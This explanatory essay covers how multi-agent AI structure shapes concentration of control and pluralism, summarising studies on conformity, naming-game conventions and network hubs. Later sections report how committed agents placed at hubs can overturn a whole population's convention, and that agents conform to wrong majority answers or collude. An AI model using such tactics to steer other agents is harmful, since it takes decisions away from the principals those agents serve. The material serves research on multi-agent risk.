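# How the structure of multi-agent AI systems affects concentration of control and pluralism

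## What control, concentration and pluralism mean among AI agents

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps. In most current agents, a large language model chooses each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, describes the steps as a loop in which the model plans, acts with the tools it has, observes the result and plans again. Two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know form a multi-agent system. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When several agents work on the same matter, a few of them may decide the result, or many may have a say in it.

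Reid and colleagues got the impression from talks with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups in mid-2026 that few organisations deliberately connect their agents so far. But different employees' assistants can already encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and codebases. Suppose four colleagues each have an assistant, and the assistants must set a time for a weekly meeting and book a room.

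Whose preferred hour wins depends partly on factors outside the agents. One is the topology, or the pattern of links between them. Every assistant may be able to read all four calendars, or one assistant may collect everyone's free hours and pass on a summary. Another factor is the interaction rules, such as whether the first booking stands or the four vote. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) count among such rules which actions a platform permits, what information it makes visible, how it settles conflicts and what follows from a violation. A third factor is the distribution of resources, since one colleague may pay for a faster model than the others or hold the only budget for rooms. A change in any of these can move the meeting to another colleague's preferred hour even if the assistants themselves stay the same.

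### Topologies

In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next, and the last one produces the result. In a ring, the last agent passes its output back to the first. A star has one agent in the centre, and all the others communicate only through it. A tree repeats that arrangement in layers, like an organisation chart. In a fully connected network, every agent is linked to every other. "Mesh" is a looser word for a network in which each agent has several links but not all possible ones. *Corrupting Ties* (2026), an experiment with groups of five agents, uses it for a network in which each agent sees the answers of three of the other four.

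Larger networks often have hubs, which are members with many more links than most. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) describes this pattern as familiar from online platforms. A hub resembles the centre of a star, except that messages can usually bypass it. *Topology Matters* (2025) includes an intermediate form, a star with a ring around its edge, which lets the outer agents reach their neighbours without going through the centre.

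A diagram of the links between agents doesn't show who decides. In *Corrupting Ties*, the fully connected and mesh groups choose the answer by majority vote after three rounds, while the star, chain and ring groups leave it to one designated agent. If a star and a mesh behave differently in such a design, the links or the decision rule could be the cause, and the comparison alone cannot show which, since a star could also hold a vote and a fully connected group could have a chair. The diagram also shows only which messages are possible, and an agent linked to all the others may still send messages that none of them use. *MESA* (2026), a paper on the security of communication between agents, therefore separates an agent's position in the declared network from how much the final output actually depends on that agent.

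### Authority, influence and resources

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even against resistance. Since it is debatable whether software favours anything, control in a system of agents can be defined more simply as the power to determine a collective outcome, regardless of what goes on inside the agent that has it.

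Control in this sense takes at least three forms, and different agents can hold them. The team leader's assistant might have formal authority because only it can confirm a booking. Another assistant might have influence because it always circulates the first shortlist of hours and most meetings end up at an hour it proposed, even though it cannot confirm anything. A third might control a resource, the large meeting room, which it must release before anyone can hold a meeting of more than four people. Taking the right of confirmation away from the leader's assistant to spread control more evenly would not change who controls the shortlist or the room.

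Earlier research on companies and states drew a similar distinction. In *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) review methods for measuring power that comes from a position in a network. One method traces chains of shareholdings up to an owner whom nobody else controls. They note that this method identifies formal authority rather than functional influence and overlooks the intermediaries along the chain. Other methods identify brokers, which connect two otherwise unconnected groups and can filter or hold back what passes between them, whatever their official rank.

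### Many agents, few principals

Pluralism is a state in which several independent parties keep real influence and different choices can persist. Calling a multi-agent system plural therefore requires specifying the parties, because a system can have plurality among its agents without plurality among its principals, or the reverse. For example, a firm that runs a thousand agents is their only principal. The agents may disagree, vote and specialise, and the system may be plural among them, but the firm can rewrite or switch off all of them.

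Lee and colleagues give the example of a planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together. The three have different roles but no objectives of their own, so the smallest independent unit is the whole team. Another example is trading programs on a stock exchange, which serve many competing firms and follow strategies that the firms fixed in advance. Lee and colleagues call this a society of the firms rather than of the programs. On this view, the exchange has many principals but hardly any independent agents.

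Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who governs the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation has authority over the entire system. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. Open environments have no central authority. The plurality of principals tends to increase along this scale, but an open environment could still fill up with the agents of one rich principal.

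Counting principals can overstate how widely control is spread, because companies with different names may have the same owner. Abeltino and colleagues cite a study of transnational corporations by Vitali and colleagues, which found that 737 shareholders, about 0.6 per cent of the total, controlled nearly 80 per cent of the corporations' operating revenue, much of it through chains of ownership. Even agents with separate owners may run on the same underlying model and therefore make similar choices.

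### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which control rests with few agents or few principals. Measuring it requires choosing something to count. Suppose that over many weeks the first assistant proposed the chosen meeting time in 70 per cent of cases, and each of the other three did so in 10 per cent. Their shares of influence, in this narrow sense, are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

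The Gini coefficient measures inequality through the differences between all pairs of members. For n members with values x₁ to xₙ and mean μ,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ).

The Gini coefficient (G) is 0 when every member has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. Among the four assistants, the first one's share differs from each of the other three by 0.6. The formula counts every pair in both directions, so the differences add up to 3.6. The divisor is 2 × 16 × 0.25 = 8, so G is 0.45. With only four members, G cannot exceed 0.75, so comparisons between small and large groups need care.

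The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares. Squaring gives large holders extra weight. Here the index is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. One divided by the index is the effective number, the number of equal holders that would produce the same index. Some papers instead calculate an effective number from entropy, as the exponential of −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of member i. That version gives small holders somewhat more weight.

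| Measure | Four equal shares | Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.45 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Effective number (one divided by the index) | 4 | about 1.9 |
| Effective number (entropy version) | 4 | about 2.6 |

So four assistants take part, but by the first version influence is about as concentrated as if two equal ones did.

Either the Gini coefficient or the effective number can change while the other stays the same. Two agents with equal shares and a thousand agents with equal shares both have a Gini of 0, but their effective numbers are 2 and 1,000. If four idle agents join four equal ones, the Gini rises from 0 to 0.5 and the effective number stays at 4. The effective number is usually more useful for questions about pluralism, because it depends on both the number of holders and how unequal they are. *Social Networks of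 LLM Agents* (2026) applies a measure of this family to different topologies in a mathematical model of twelve-agent groups. The effective size was always 12 when all agents had the same number of links, but it fell under some settings in networks with a concentrated hub.

All of these measures depend on what is counted. In a single snapshot of a live competition between agents, *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) found a Gini of 0.58 for the agents' scores and 0.745 for their nodes, a rawer count of activity. Taxes and refunds had made the scores more equal. The uncertainty intervals (0.41 to 0.72 and 0.57 to 0.84) overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found a Gini of 0.839 for activity, and ten of the 486 communities with any posts held 85.1 per cent of all posts.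 Posting there is extremely concentrated, but an agent can post a lot without changing what others do.

The shares also don't show how a decision rule converts them into outcomes, a limitation that Abeltino and colleagues point out for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If the shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 were voting weights under simple majority, the first agent would decide every vote, and an effective number of 1.9 would be too high. For weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the effective number of about 2.1 is too low, because any two of the three agents have a majority and all three are therefore equally powerful. The Shapley-Shubik index measures how often each voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one, across all the orders in which voters could join. It assigns a third to each of these three agents.

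### Enforced rules, prompts and trained values

Suppose the office wants no assistant to book more than two rooms a week. The booking software can refuse a third request. This is a structural safeguard, a limit built into the system around the agents, and it works whether or not an assistant tries to book more. Caps, sanctions, votes and divisions of authority are all structural safeguards. The assistant's developer can also train the model to leave rooms for others. This approach relies on agent-level values, the dispositions that an agent brings to any system, chiefly from training.

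An instruction in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts work, is neither a structural safeguard nor a trained value. "Do not book more than two rooms" enforces nothing, because the third request will still go through if the assistant sends it. The instruction also leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) explains this for facts: the model can use a new fact from the prompt during that query or session, but its weights remain the same. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, does change them. The same is true of instructions. A prohibition in a prompt may work very well, but an experiment that tests one does not test a structural safeguard or a trained value.

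*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that safeguards would be necessary even if each agent had good values. An agent can be fully aligned, meaning that it acts on its principal's values and preferences, and still conflict with another aligned agent whose principal wants something else. Even agents with very similar objectives can produce disastrous results if they fail to coordinate.

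There is also evidence that structure alone does not determine the result. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, who placed agents in a repeated social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by holding back but all do better if all contribute. Populations of Claude agents cooperated around 80 to 90 per cent of the time over successive generations. GPT-4 populations began at about 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini populations often fell below 60 per cent. These models are old, and their ranking is probably a poor guide to current ones, but it is hard to attribute such a large gap to the rules when all three played the same game.

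### Why concentration worries people, and what speaks for it

In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar notes that power is already quite concentrated, with almost six billion people living in countries without free and fair elections, but that it is still partly spread out, since no company earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's GDP. She worries that advanced AI could remove much of this remaining spread, for instance by giving small groups surveillance and persuasion tools to entrench themselves.

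That is a worry about AI and society at large. For systems of interacting agents the most comprehensive map of dangers is the taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues. It has three failure modes. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; in conflict, agents with different goals do; and in collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, as in a market. Seven risk factors can bring these failures about:

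- information asymmetries, where some agents know what others do not;
- network effects, where small changes in agents or links alter the behaviour of the whole;
- selection pressures, through which training and competition favour undesirable traits;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other;
- problems of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, meaning goals or capabilities that only the collective has;
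- multi-agent security, the new kinds of attack that such systems make possible.

Hammond and colleagues don't give concentration of control its own entry, but they discuss it under others. Under network effects, they describe how agents might come to prefer dealing with other AI systems, which could give some systems a more central role than anyone intended and distribute power unequally. They also expect many agents to run on a few models, which makes those models critical points for everything built on them. In their discussion of ethics, they warn of "agentic inequality", where people with stronger or more numerous agents out-negotiate everybody else. Lee and colleagues address an everyday example, suggesting allocation caps or priority queues in case the agents of well-resourced users keep taking all the appointment slots.

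Still, a central agent can help information spread quickly, as in a star network, though everything then depends on that agent. *Dynamic Generation of Multi-LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) cites earlier work on this trade-off. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent, and they observe that a fault can be difficult to locate in a long chain of actions. Assigning responsibility would presumably be easier if a single agent, with a single principal behind it, made the final decision.

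Concentration of effort may be part of how groups of agents do difficult work. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) gave groups of 8 to 512 agents the same model, prompt and tools and recorded more than 1.5 million interactions. Effort was concentrated in a small subset of agents, more so in larger groups. Venkatesh and Cui attribute this to a reinforcement process that makes complex collective reasoning possible but also leaves more and more of the reasoning unmerged. An intervention that made agents merge their results when too many branches were open reduced the dominance of the top agents but did not eliminate it, and task success improved by 2 to 12 per cent. This is decent evidence that groups can work well with some inequality of effort and can work better with less. However, the study measured how much each agent contributed and whether tasks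 succeeded, not whose interests the decisions served.

In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) treats asymmetry as a product of interaction itself, to be observed and where necessary contested, rather than a defect for engineers to remove. He let language-model agents draw on a shared canvas in a symmetric network, with no goal or coordinator, and reports that a hierarchy of attention formed among them. Auber calls the results preliminary, and the design gives further reason for caution. The clearest hierarchy appeared in the last of four phases, when the agents could see a ranking of who predicted the canvas best and imitation had become preferential, so much of the inequality may have come from the ranking. The second phase, which only limited how much the agents could describe, is a better test of whether equal agents become unequal on their own, and there he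 found only a first asymmetry.

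## Agent populations that agree without a leader

A group of agents can settle on a single choice even if no agent has more power than the others. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which all agents run on the same model, get the same kind of information and act equally often. Control in these groups is spread about as evenly as possible, but many of them start with two choices and end with one.

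De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, ran such an experiment with ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. *Science Advances* published a later version in 2026. Each group began evenly split between two meaningless letters, such as "k" and "z". At each step the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents and their current letters, and asked which letter it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and did not see its own current letter. The prompt offered no reward and did not ask for agreement. Models often favour a particular letter, so the researchers swapped the two letters at random between steps, which cancelled out mild preferences.

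With 50 agents and about ten updates per agent, groups of GPT-4 Turbo and of Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs. Groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo and of Claude 3 Haiku never did. Groups of Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards agreement but did not become unanimous in that time.

### The majority force

Let m be the share of agents on the first option minus the share on the second, so that m is 0 at an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. De Marzo and colleagues found that an agent chooses the first option with a probability of approximately

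P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either side, and at a very large β it always joins the larger one.

Suppose 60 per cent of a large group support k and 40 per cent support z, so m is 0.2. If β is 3, then βm is 0.6, tanh(0.6) is about 0.54, and the next agent chooses k with probability 0.77. If every agent chose again from that same list, about 77 per cent would support k. Given a list with 77 per cent for k, the probability rises to 0.96. The effective number of choices, calculated from the squared shares, falls from 1.9 to 1.6 and then to 1.1. But if β is 0.5, the first probability is only 0.55, which is less than the 60 per cent who already support k, so the majority shrinks towards an even split.

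A small chance lead grows if β is above 1 and fades if β is below 1. This is because tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm near an even split, so new choices favor the majority β times as much as existing ones do. The same equation describes the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, where each atom tends to align with the average of all the others.

A growing lead doesn't always end in unanimity. The lead, m, stops growing where m = tanh(βm), which for β = 1.5 is a split of about 93 to 7. Only a random fluctuation can then remove the last dissenters. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that ordinary fluctuations are enough once β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, or roughly 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that threshold a minority persists, but its members keep changing because the agents have no memory.

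### Limits on group size

For most of the models, β fell as the group grew, while the threshold for unanimity rises with group size. Agreement starts to take impractically long at the size where the two meet. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested, so its limit is unknown. They also let a group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents split whenever it failed to agree, and it kept splitting until the subgroups were small enough to agree.

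A large population of weak models may therefore keep some diversity because it can't agree. This protects pluralism poorly, since the size of the largest group that could agree grew roughly exponentially with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

The exact limits are somewhat uncertain. The test of how quickly 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents agree was run only once, and Llama 3 70B produced a very different curve with two of five differently worded prompts. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model followed the same law, but the 2025 preprint makes an exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which to some extent went against small majorities.

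When the researchers asked for the most frequent letter in a nearly balanced sequence of 501, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75 per cent. An inability to count long lists therefore doesn't seem to explain why weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo did not join the majority. The difference seems to lie in how models respond to a list they take to be other agents' choices.

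### Newer models and opinions with content

All ten models are from 2023 and 2024. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran a similar experiment on nine others, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They replaced the letters with 100 pairs of opinions. Most were political, such as mandatory or voluntary voting, and six were neutral, such as tea or coffee. The formula now needed a second number, h, for the model's own bias:

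P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

With h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split behaves as an unbiased agent would if it saw 60 to 40. When β is above 1 and the bias is small enough, the group has two stable states, and one of them goes against the bias. The condition is

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

which for β = 2 allows a bias of up to about 0.27.

For example, groups of fifty Gemma 3 27B agents always moved to "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split between that and "biological sex classification". When 90 per cent of the agents started on "biological sex classification", almost all groups settled on it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the bias was too strong for an initial majority to overcome, and groups returned to renewable energy from any starting point. The condition held for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs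 with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with Gemini and about 30 per cent with the GPT model.

Majority-following has persisted beyond the first ten models, and De Marzo and colleagues report that it is stronger in more capable models. The evidence is weaker for the strongest current models, because GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are smaller, cheaper versions and both ran with reasoning at a minimum or switched off. An agent that reasons through a question might resist the majority, or might find reasons to join it.

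The word "misalignment" in the title is also too strong. A group counts as misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, regardless of which option is better. For example, a group of agents that lean towards coffee would count as misaligned if it settled on tea.

Conformity can also lead to errors. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a separate preprint by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia on visual tasks such as matching the lengths of lines. The models made no mistakes alone, but they began to give the wrong answer when told in the prompt that a group had chosen it. They conformed more often when the group was described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots".

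### Collective preferences in the naming game

In De Marzo's experiments, each agent sees what the whole group has chosen, but agreement can also spread among agents that see only one partner at a time. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), using the naming game, an established model of how conventions form.

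The standard group had 24 agents. At each step the program paired two of them at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten without knowing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. Its prompt described a two-player game and never mentioned a wider group. Even so, with three of the four models the whole group used one letter by about the fifteenth round, while the fourth, Llama 2 70B, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

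The winning letter was often predictable. When Llama 3.1 70B agents with no memory had to choose between Q and M, they picked M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is not significantly different from a coin toss. But all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. They report it for all four models, although the evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this pair is weak. Of its 40 groups, 26 settled on the favoured letter, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

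The bias comes from how agents react to their own history. After one encounter, Llama 3.1 treats the letters almost symmetrically, keeping a letter that matched and otherwise switching to the partner's. The asymmetry starts with the third choice. An agent that failed with M and then with Q returns to M with a probability of 0.85, while an agent that failed with Q and then with M returns to Q with a probability of only 0.45. M is therefore involved in slightly more successes, and as more agents remember it as a success, its lead grows.

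Each agent does have the preference, but only after certain experiences, so a test with an empty memory cannot detect it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, built their simulations from single agents. They measured how one agent responds to every possible memory and let thousands of simulated agents follow those probabilities. The results agreed closely with runs of the actual models. Quadir, who wrote the university's summary of the study, therefore goes too far in claiming that no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal such group outcomes. With two words and five remembered encounters, there are only 1,024 full memories to check. Checking every memory would be hopeless for agents that hold open-ended conversations, so it is still good practice to test groups of many sizes, as Baronchelli, the study's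 senior author, advises in Quadir's summary.

Flint and colleagues tested four models on eleven pairs of words with social meaning. Interaction strengthened some individual preferences, created others where agents had none, and reversed a few. When asked to coordinate on "her" or "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", though single agents of all four models were initially nearly neutral. Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the word pair. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more moved to "gay".

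In De Marzo's first experiment, by contrast, large groups had more trouble agreeing. The interaction rules probably explain the difference. In that experiment, a bigger group means a longer list for each agent to read, and the majority has less influence. In the naming game, an agent meets one partner at a time, regardless of group size, and gets points for matching. So a designer can't predict from the number of agents alone whether diversity will survive.

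### Committed minorities

A committed minority can sometimes overturn a group's convention. Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on one of two letters, then added agents that always played the other. They counted the convention as overturned when 95 per cent of recent encounters were successful again. The number of committed agents needed depended on the model and on whether the group had started with the letter it collectively favours (the strong convention) or the other (the weak convention).

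| Model | Population | Needed to overturn the strong convention | Needed to overturn the weak convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak convention without any outside push. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory and only three runs per condition, compared with ten for the others. Still, one agent out of 48 moved all the rest, which is a striking concentration of influence. That agent never changed its choice but had no rank, extra links or resources, and the group was already inclined to leave the old convention. Agents were paired at random, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when committed agents are central in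 a network.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found a similar effect with opinions. They added 35 agents that always supported one side to a group of 50 Gemma agents and later removed them. On the gender question, the group kept the opinion the 35 had pushed it towards, but on renewable energy even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The 35 made up 41 per cent of the enlarged group, though for some opinion pairs the researchers found that fewer than one committed agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough. They also point out that each agent responds to the choices it sees, so a minority that posts more than its share can look like a majority.

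### Why many agents may be few voices

Agents can also agree without influencing each other, because training gave them the same leanings. In the naming game, for example, when the list contained all 26 letters, every group of Llama 3 agents settled on A, the letter that nearly all of them chose at the start. In De Marzo's first experiment, however, the starting choices were evenly split and the letters were meaningless, so agreement came from conformity.

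Shared leanings reduce the number of independent opinions in a group. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, the average answer of n agents is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about 10. More agents would barely help, since the result can never exceed 1/ρ. A vote among a thousand copies of one model could look like a broad consensus and contain little more information than a small committee.

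Using different models is an obvious remedy, provided that the models really differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. In its best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their responses supposedly fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, and several methods of analysis contradicted the two clusters. They also object to the baseline, which compares answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, because answers to the same question will naturally be more alike. Some excess similarity still remained, and prompting for variety reliably increased the measured diversity. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

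The correlation between different models is thus probably above zero, but this dispute is not a sound basis for estimating it. In the naming game, two models settled on "her" and two on "his", which is some evidence that models really do differ. Flint and colleagues tested only groups of identical agents, so their results don't show whether a mixed population would keep both words in use or settle on one.

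Similarity between agents also affects who has control. No agent is in charge in a group of copies, but the company that trained the model has shaped the leanings of all of them. If a thousand people each send an agent that runs on the same model, that company's choices may tip the result on any point their instructions leave open.

### When agreement does harm

The loss of diversity in these experiments often harms nobody. If the assistants in an office all come to write dates in the same format, their owners save time and give up nothing they cared about. Conventions such as driving on one side of the road are useful because no alternative survives. De Marzo suggested to ScienceAlert that cohesive groups of agents could take on problems too large for any human team to organise.

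Agreeing on a letter is also much less than agreeing on values. An agent that answers "k" after reading a list of other agents' letters has not given up any belief about k. Even in the study with political opinions, the agents only named the side they wanted to support, without arguing for it or acting on it, and they had no record of what they had supported before. Only a different experiment could show whether an agent that names the majority's opinion would also follow it when booking a room or writing code.

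Conformity becomes a problem when one option is better than the other, or better for some principals. ScienceAlert gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase. The two stable states found in the study of opinions make this worse, because a group that settles on the inferior option may stay there after the original cause is gone.

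The evidence has a more basic gap on pluralism among principals, because none of these experiments gave the agents different people to work for. A meeting assistant whose owner can't come before ten has a reason to resist a majority for nine o'clock, but the agents in these studies had no such reason. De Marzo told Dolan that he expects goals and rewards to make coordination easier. That seems plausible for shared goals but much less so for competing ones.

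## Hubs and the spread of conventions in a network

In the experiments on agreement, every agent could meet or observe every other, so no agent had a better position than the rest. Many deployed agents deal only with certain others, and some have far more contacts than most. A well-connected agent reaches more of the group directly, but its influence also depends on how much weight the others give to what they receive from it.

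### From links to influence

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how links turn into influence. Each agent holds an opinion in the form of a number, such as how many minutes a meeting should last. At every step, it replaces that number with a weighted average of the opinions it sees, including its own. If wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1, then

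xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

The agents converge on a single opinion if each can reach every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one gives some weight to itself. The final opinion is a weighted sum of the starting ones, Σᵢ sᵢ xᵢ(0), where sᵢ is the influence of agent i. The influences add up to 1 and satisfy

sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢ wᵢⱼ.

So an agent is influential if others give it weight, especially if those others are influential themselves.

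Suppose five agents form a star. The centre weighs all five opinions equally, and each outer agent splits its weight evenly between itself and the centre. For an outer agent, the equation becomes s(outer) = ½ s(outer) + ⅕ s(centre), so its influence is two fifths of the centre's. The five influences add up to 1, so the centre has 5/13, or about 0.38, and each outer agent has 2/13. If the centre starts at 60 minutes and the others at 30, the first step moves the centre to 36 and the others to 45. All five eventually settle at about 41.5, compared with 36 if they had equal influence.

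If the outer agents give the centre a weight of 0.9 and keep 0.1 for themselves, the centre's influence rises to 9/17, or about 0.53, and the meeting lasts 46 minutes. The effective number of influential agents, calculated from the squared shares of influence, falls from 4.1 to 3.0. The links are the same, so the whole change comes from the outer agents deferring more to the centre.

In this model, a single agent that gives no weight to anyone else's opinion eventually brings the whole group to its own, even from the edge of the star. Language models that choose between words don't average this way. In the experiments on committed minorities, a few agents that never changed their choice often failed to move a group. We therefore need experiments to find out whether hubs have an advantage in such groups.

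### Committed agents at the hubs

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. Its agents play the naming game with two words and a memory of five encounters. The simulation can include 1,000 to 100,000 agents because it reuses the response probabilities that Flint and colleagues had measured for Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

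The researchers compared four network structures. In the first, every agent can meet every other. In the second, each agent has exactly four randomly chosen neighbours. In the third and fourth, links are also random, but each agent has at least four and the number varies. It varies widely in the third, where agents average 8.6 links and a few hubs have up to 100. It varies little in the fourth, where the average is 4.8.

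Passaro and colleagues measured how secure a convention is by starting populations of 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word and fixing some of them permanently on the other. They looked for the smallest share of fixed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the median share over all models, word pairs and directions of change.

| Position of the committed agents | Very unequal network | Nearly equal network |
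|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the very unequal network, an attacker who controls the hubs needs about a sixth as many agents as one who controls random positions. Results vary a lot around the medians (the mean for hubs is 9.0 per cent), but controlling hubs never required a larger share of agents than controlling random positions, which never required a larger share than controlling poorly connected ones.

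Hubs seem to have an advantage mostly because they interact more often. In the main version of the simulation, each encounter uses a randomly chosen link, so an agent with 40 links has ten times as many encounters as an agent with four. In the very unequal network, the best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents have about 55 links each and together hold roughly 16 per cent of all link ends, which is also the share that random agents need. The 35 per cent with the fewest links hold between 16 and 20 per cent. This rough comparison of medians suggests that a committed minority needs a certain share of encounters rather than of the population. If so, limiting how often each agent may interact would weaken the hubs even if they kept all their links.

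Other results in the study support this. Hubs reached a given rate of successful encounters in about two thirds of the time poorly connected agents needed, but by then had taken part in about 8.4 times as many encounters. When the researchers reshuffled everyone's partners before each encounter, the hubs' lead at a high success rate hardly changed. So hubs settle early because they get more practice, and by that stage it matters little who their neighbours are.

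The effect of topology varies more when the committed agents are placed at random. As before, the strong convention is the word that a fully connected population prefers.

| Model | Strong, fully connected | Strong, four links each | Weak, fully connected | Weak, four links each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
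| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

With GPT-4o and Phi-4, conventions are clearly easier to tip on sparse networks. With QwQ-32B, this is true only of the weak convention. Llama's strong convention is harder to tip on sparse networks, and its weak convention collapses with almost no push on any network. Passaro and colleagues warn that tests in which everyone can meet everyone may overstate how robust a population is. This is right for most of their settings, but such a test would understate the robustness of Llama's strong convention.

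Llama is also the exception in how quickly agents agree. Agents running the other three models agreed fastest when fully connected and slowest with four links each. Compared with full connection, QwQ-32B agents took up to 12 times as long with four links each, but never more than 1.8 times as long with 16. For Llama, some word pairs showed no effect of topology and others showed the opposite order.

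Network structure rarely changed which word won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 had the same usual winner on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, large fully connected populations always settled on "she" rather than "he", but populations of 100,000 agents with four links each always settled on "he". Whoever designs the network can therefore occasionally determine the outcome without changing any agent, though it would be hard to predict in which cases.

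### Where local conventions survive

Agents in a network with few links can still converge on the same choice. In simulations by Passaro and colleagues, fully connected populations of Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old", but populations on the two sparsest networks always did. The effect disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours, so it depended on agents keeping the same neighbours over time.

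Lasting relationships can also protect local differences if an agent's neighbours are linked to each other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran a naming game with ten letters on eight networks of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three links. Four of the networks mixed the population well, while the other four had tighter local clusters and longer paths between them. They call these last four "centralized", but the networks have no hubs, so "clustered" is a better description. The agents remembered their last two, five or ten encounters, and each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 encounters.

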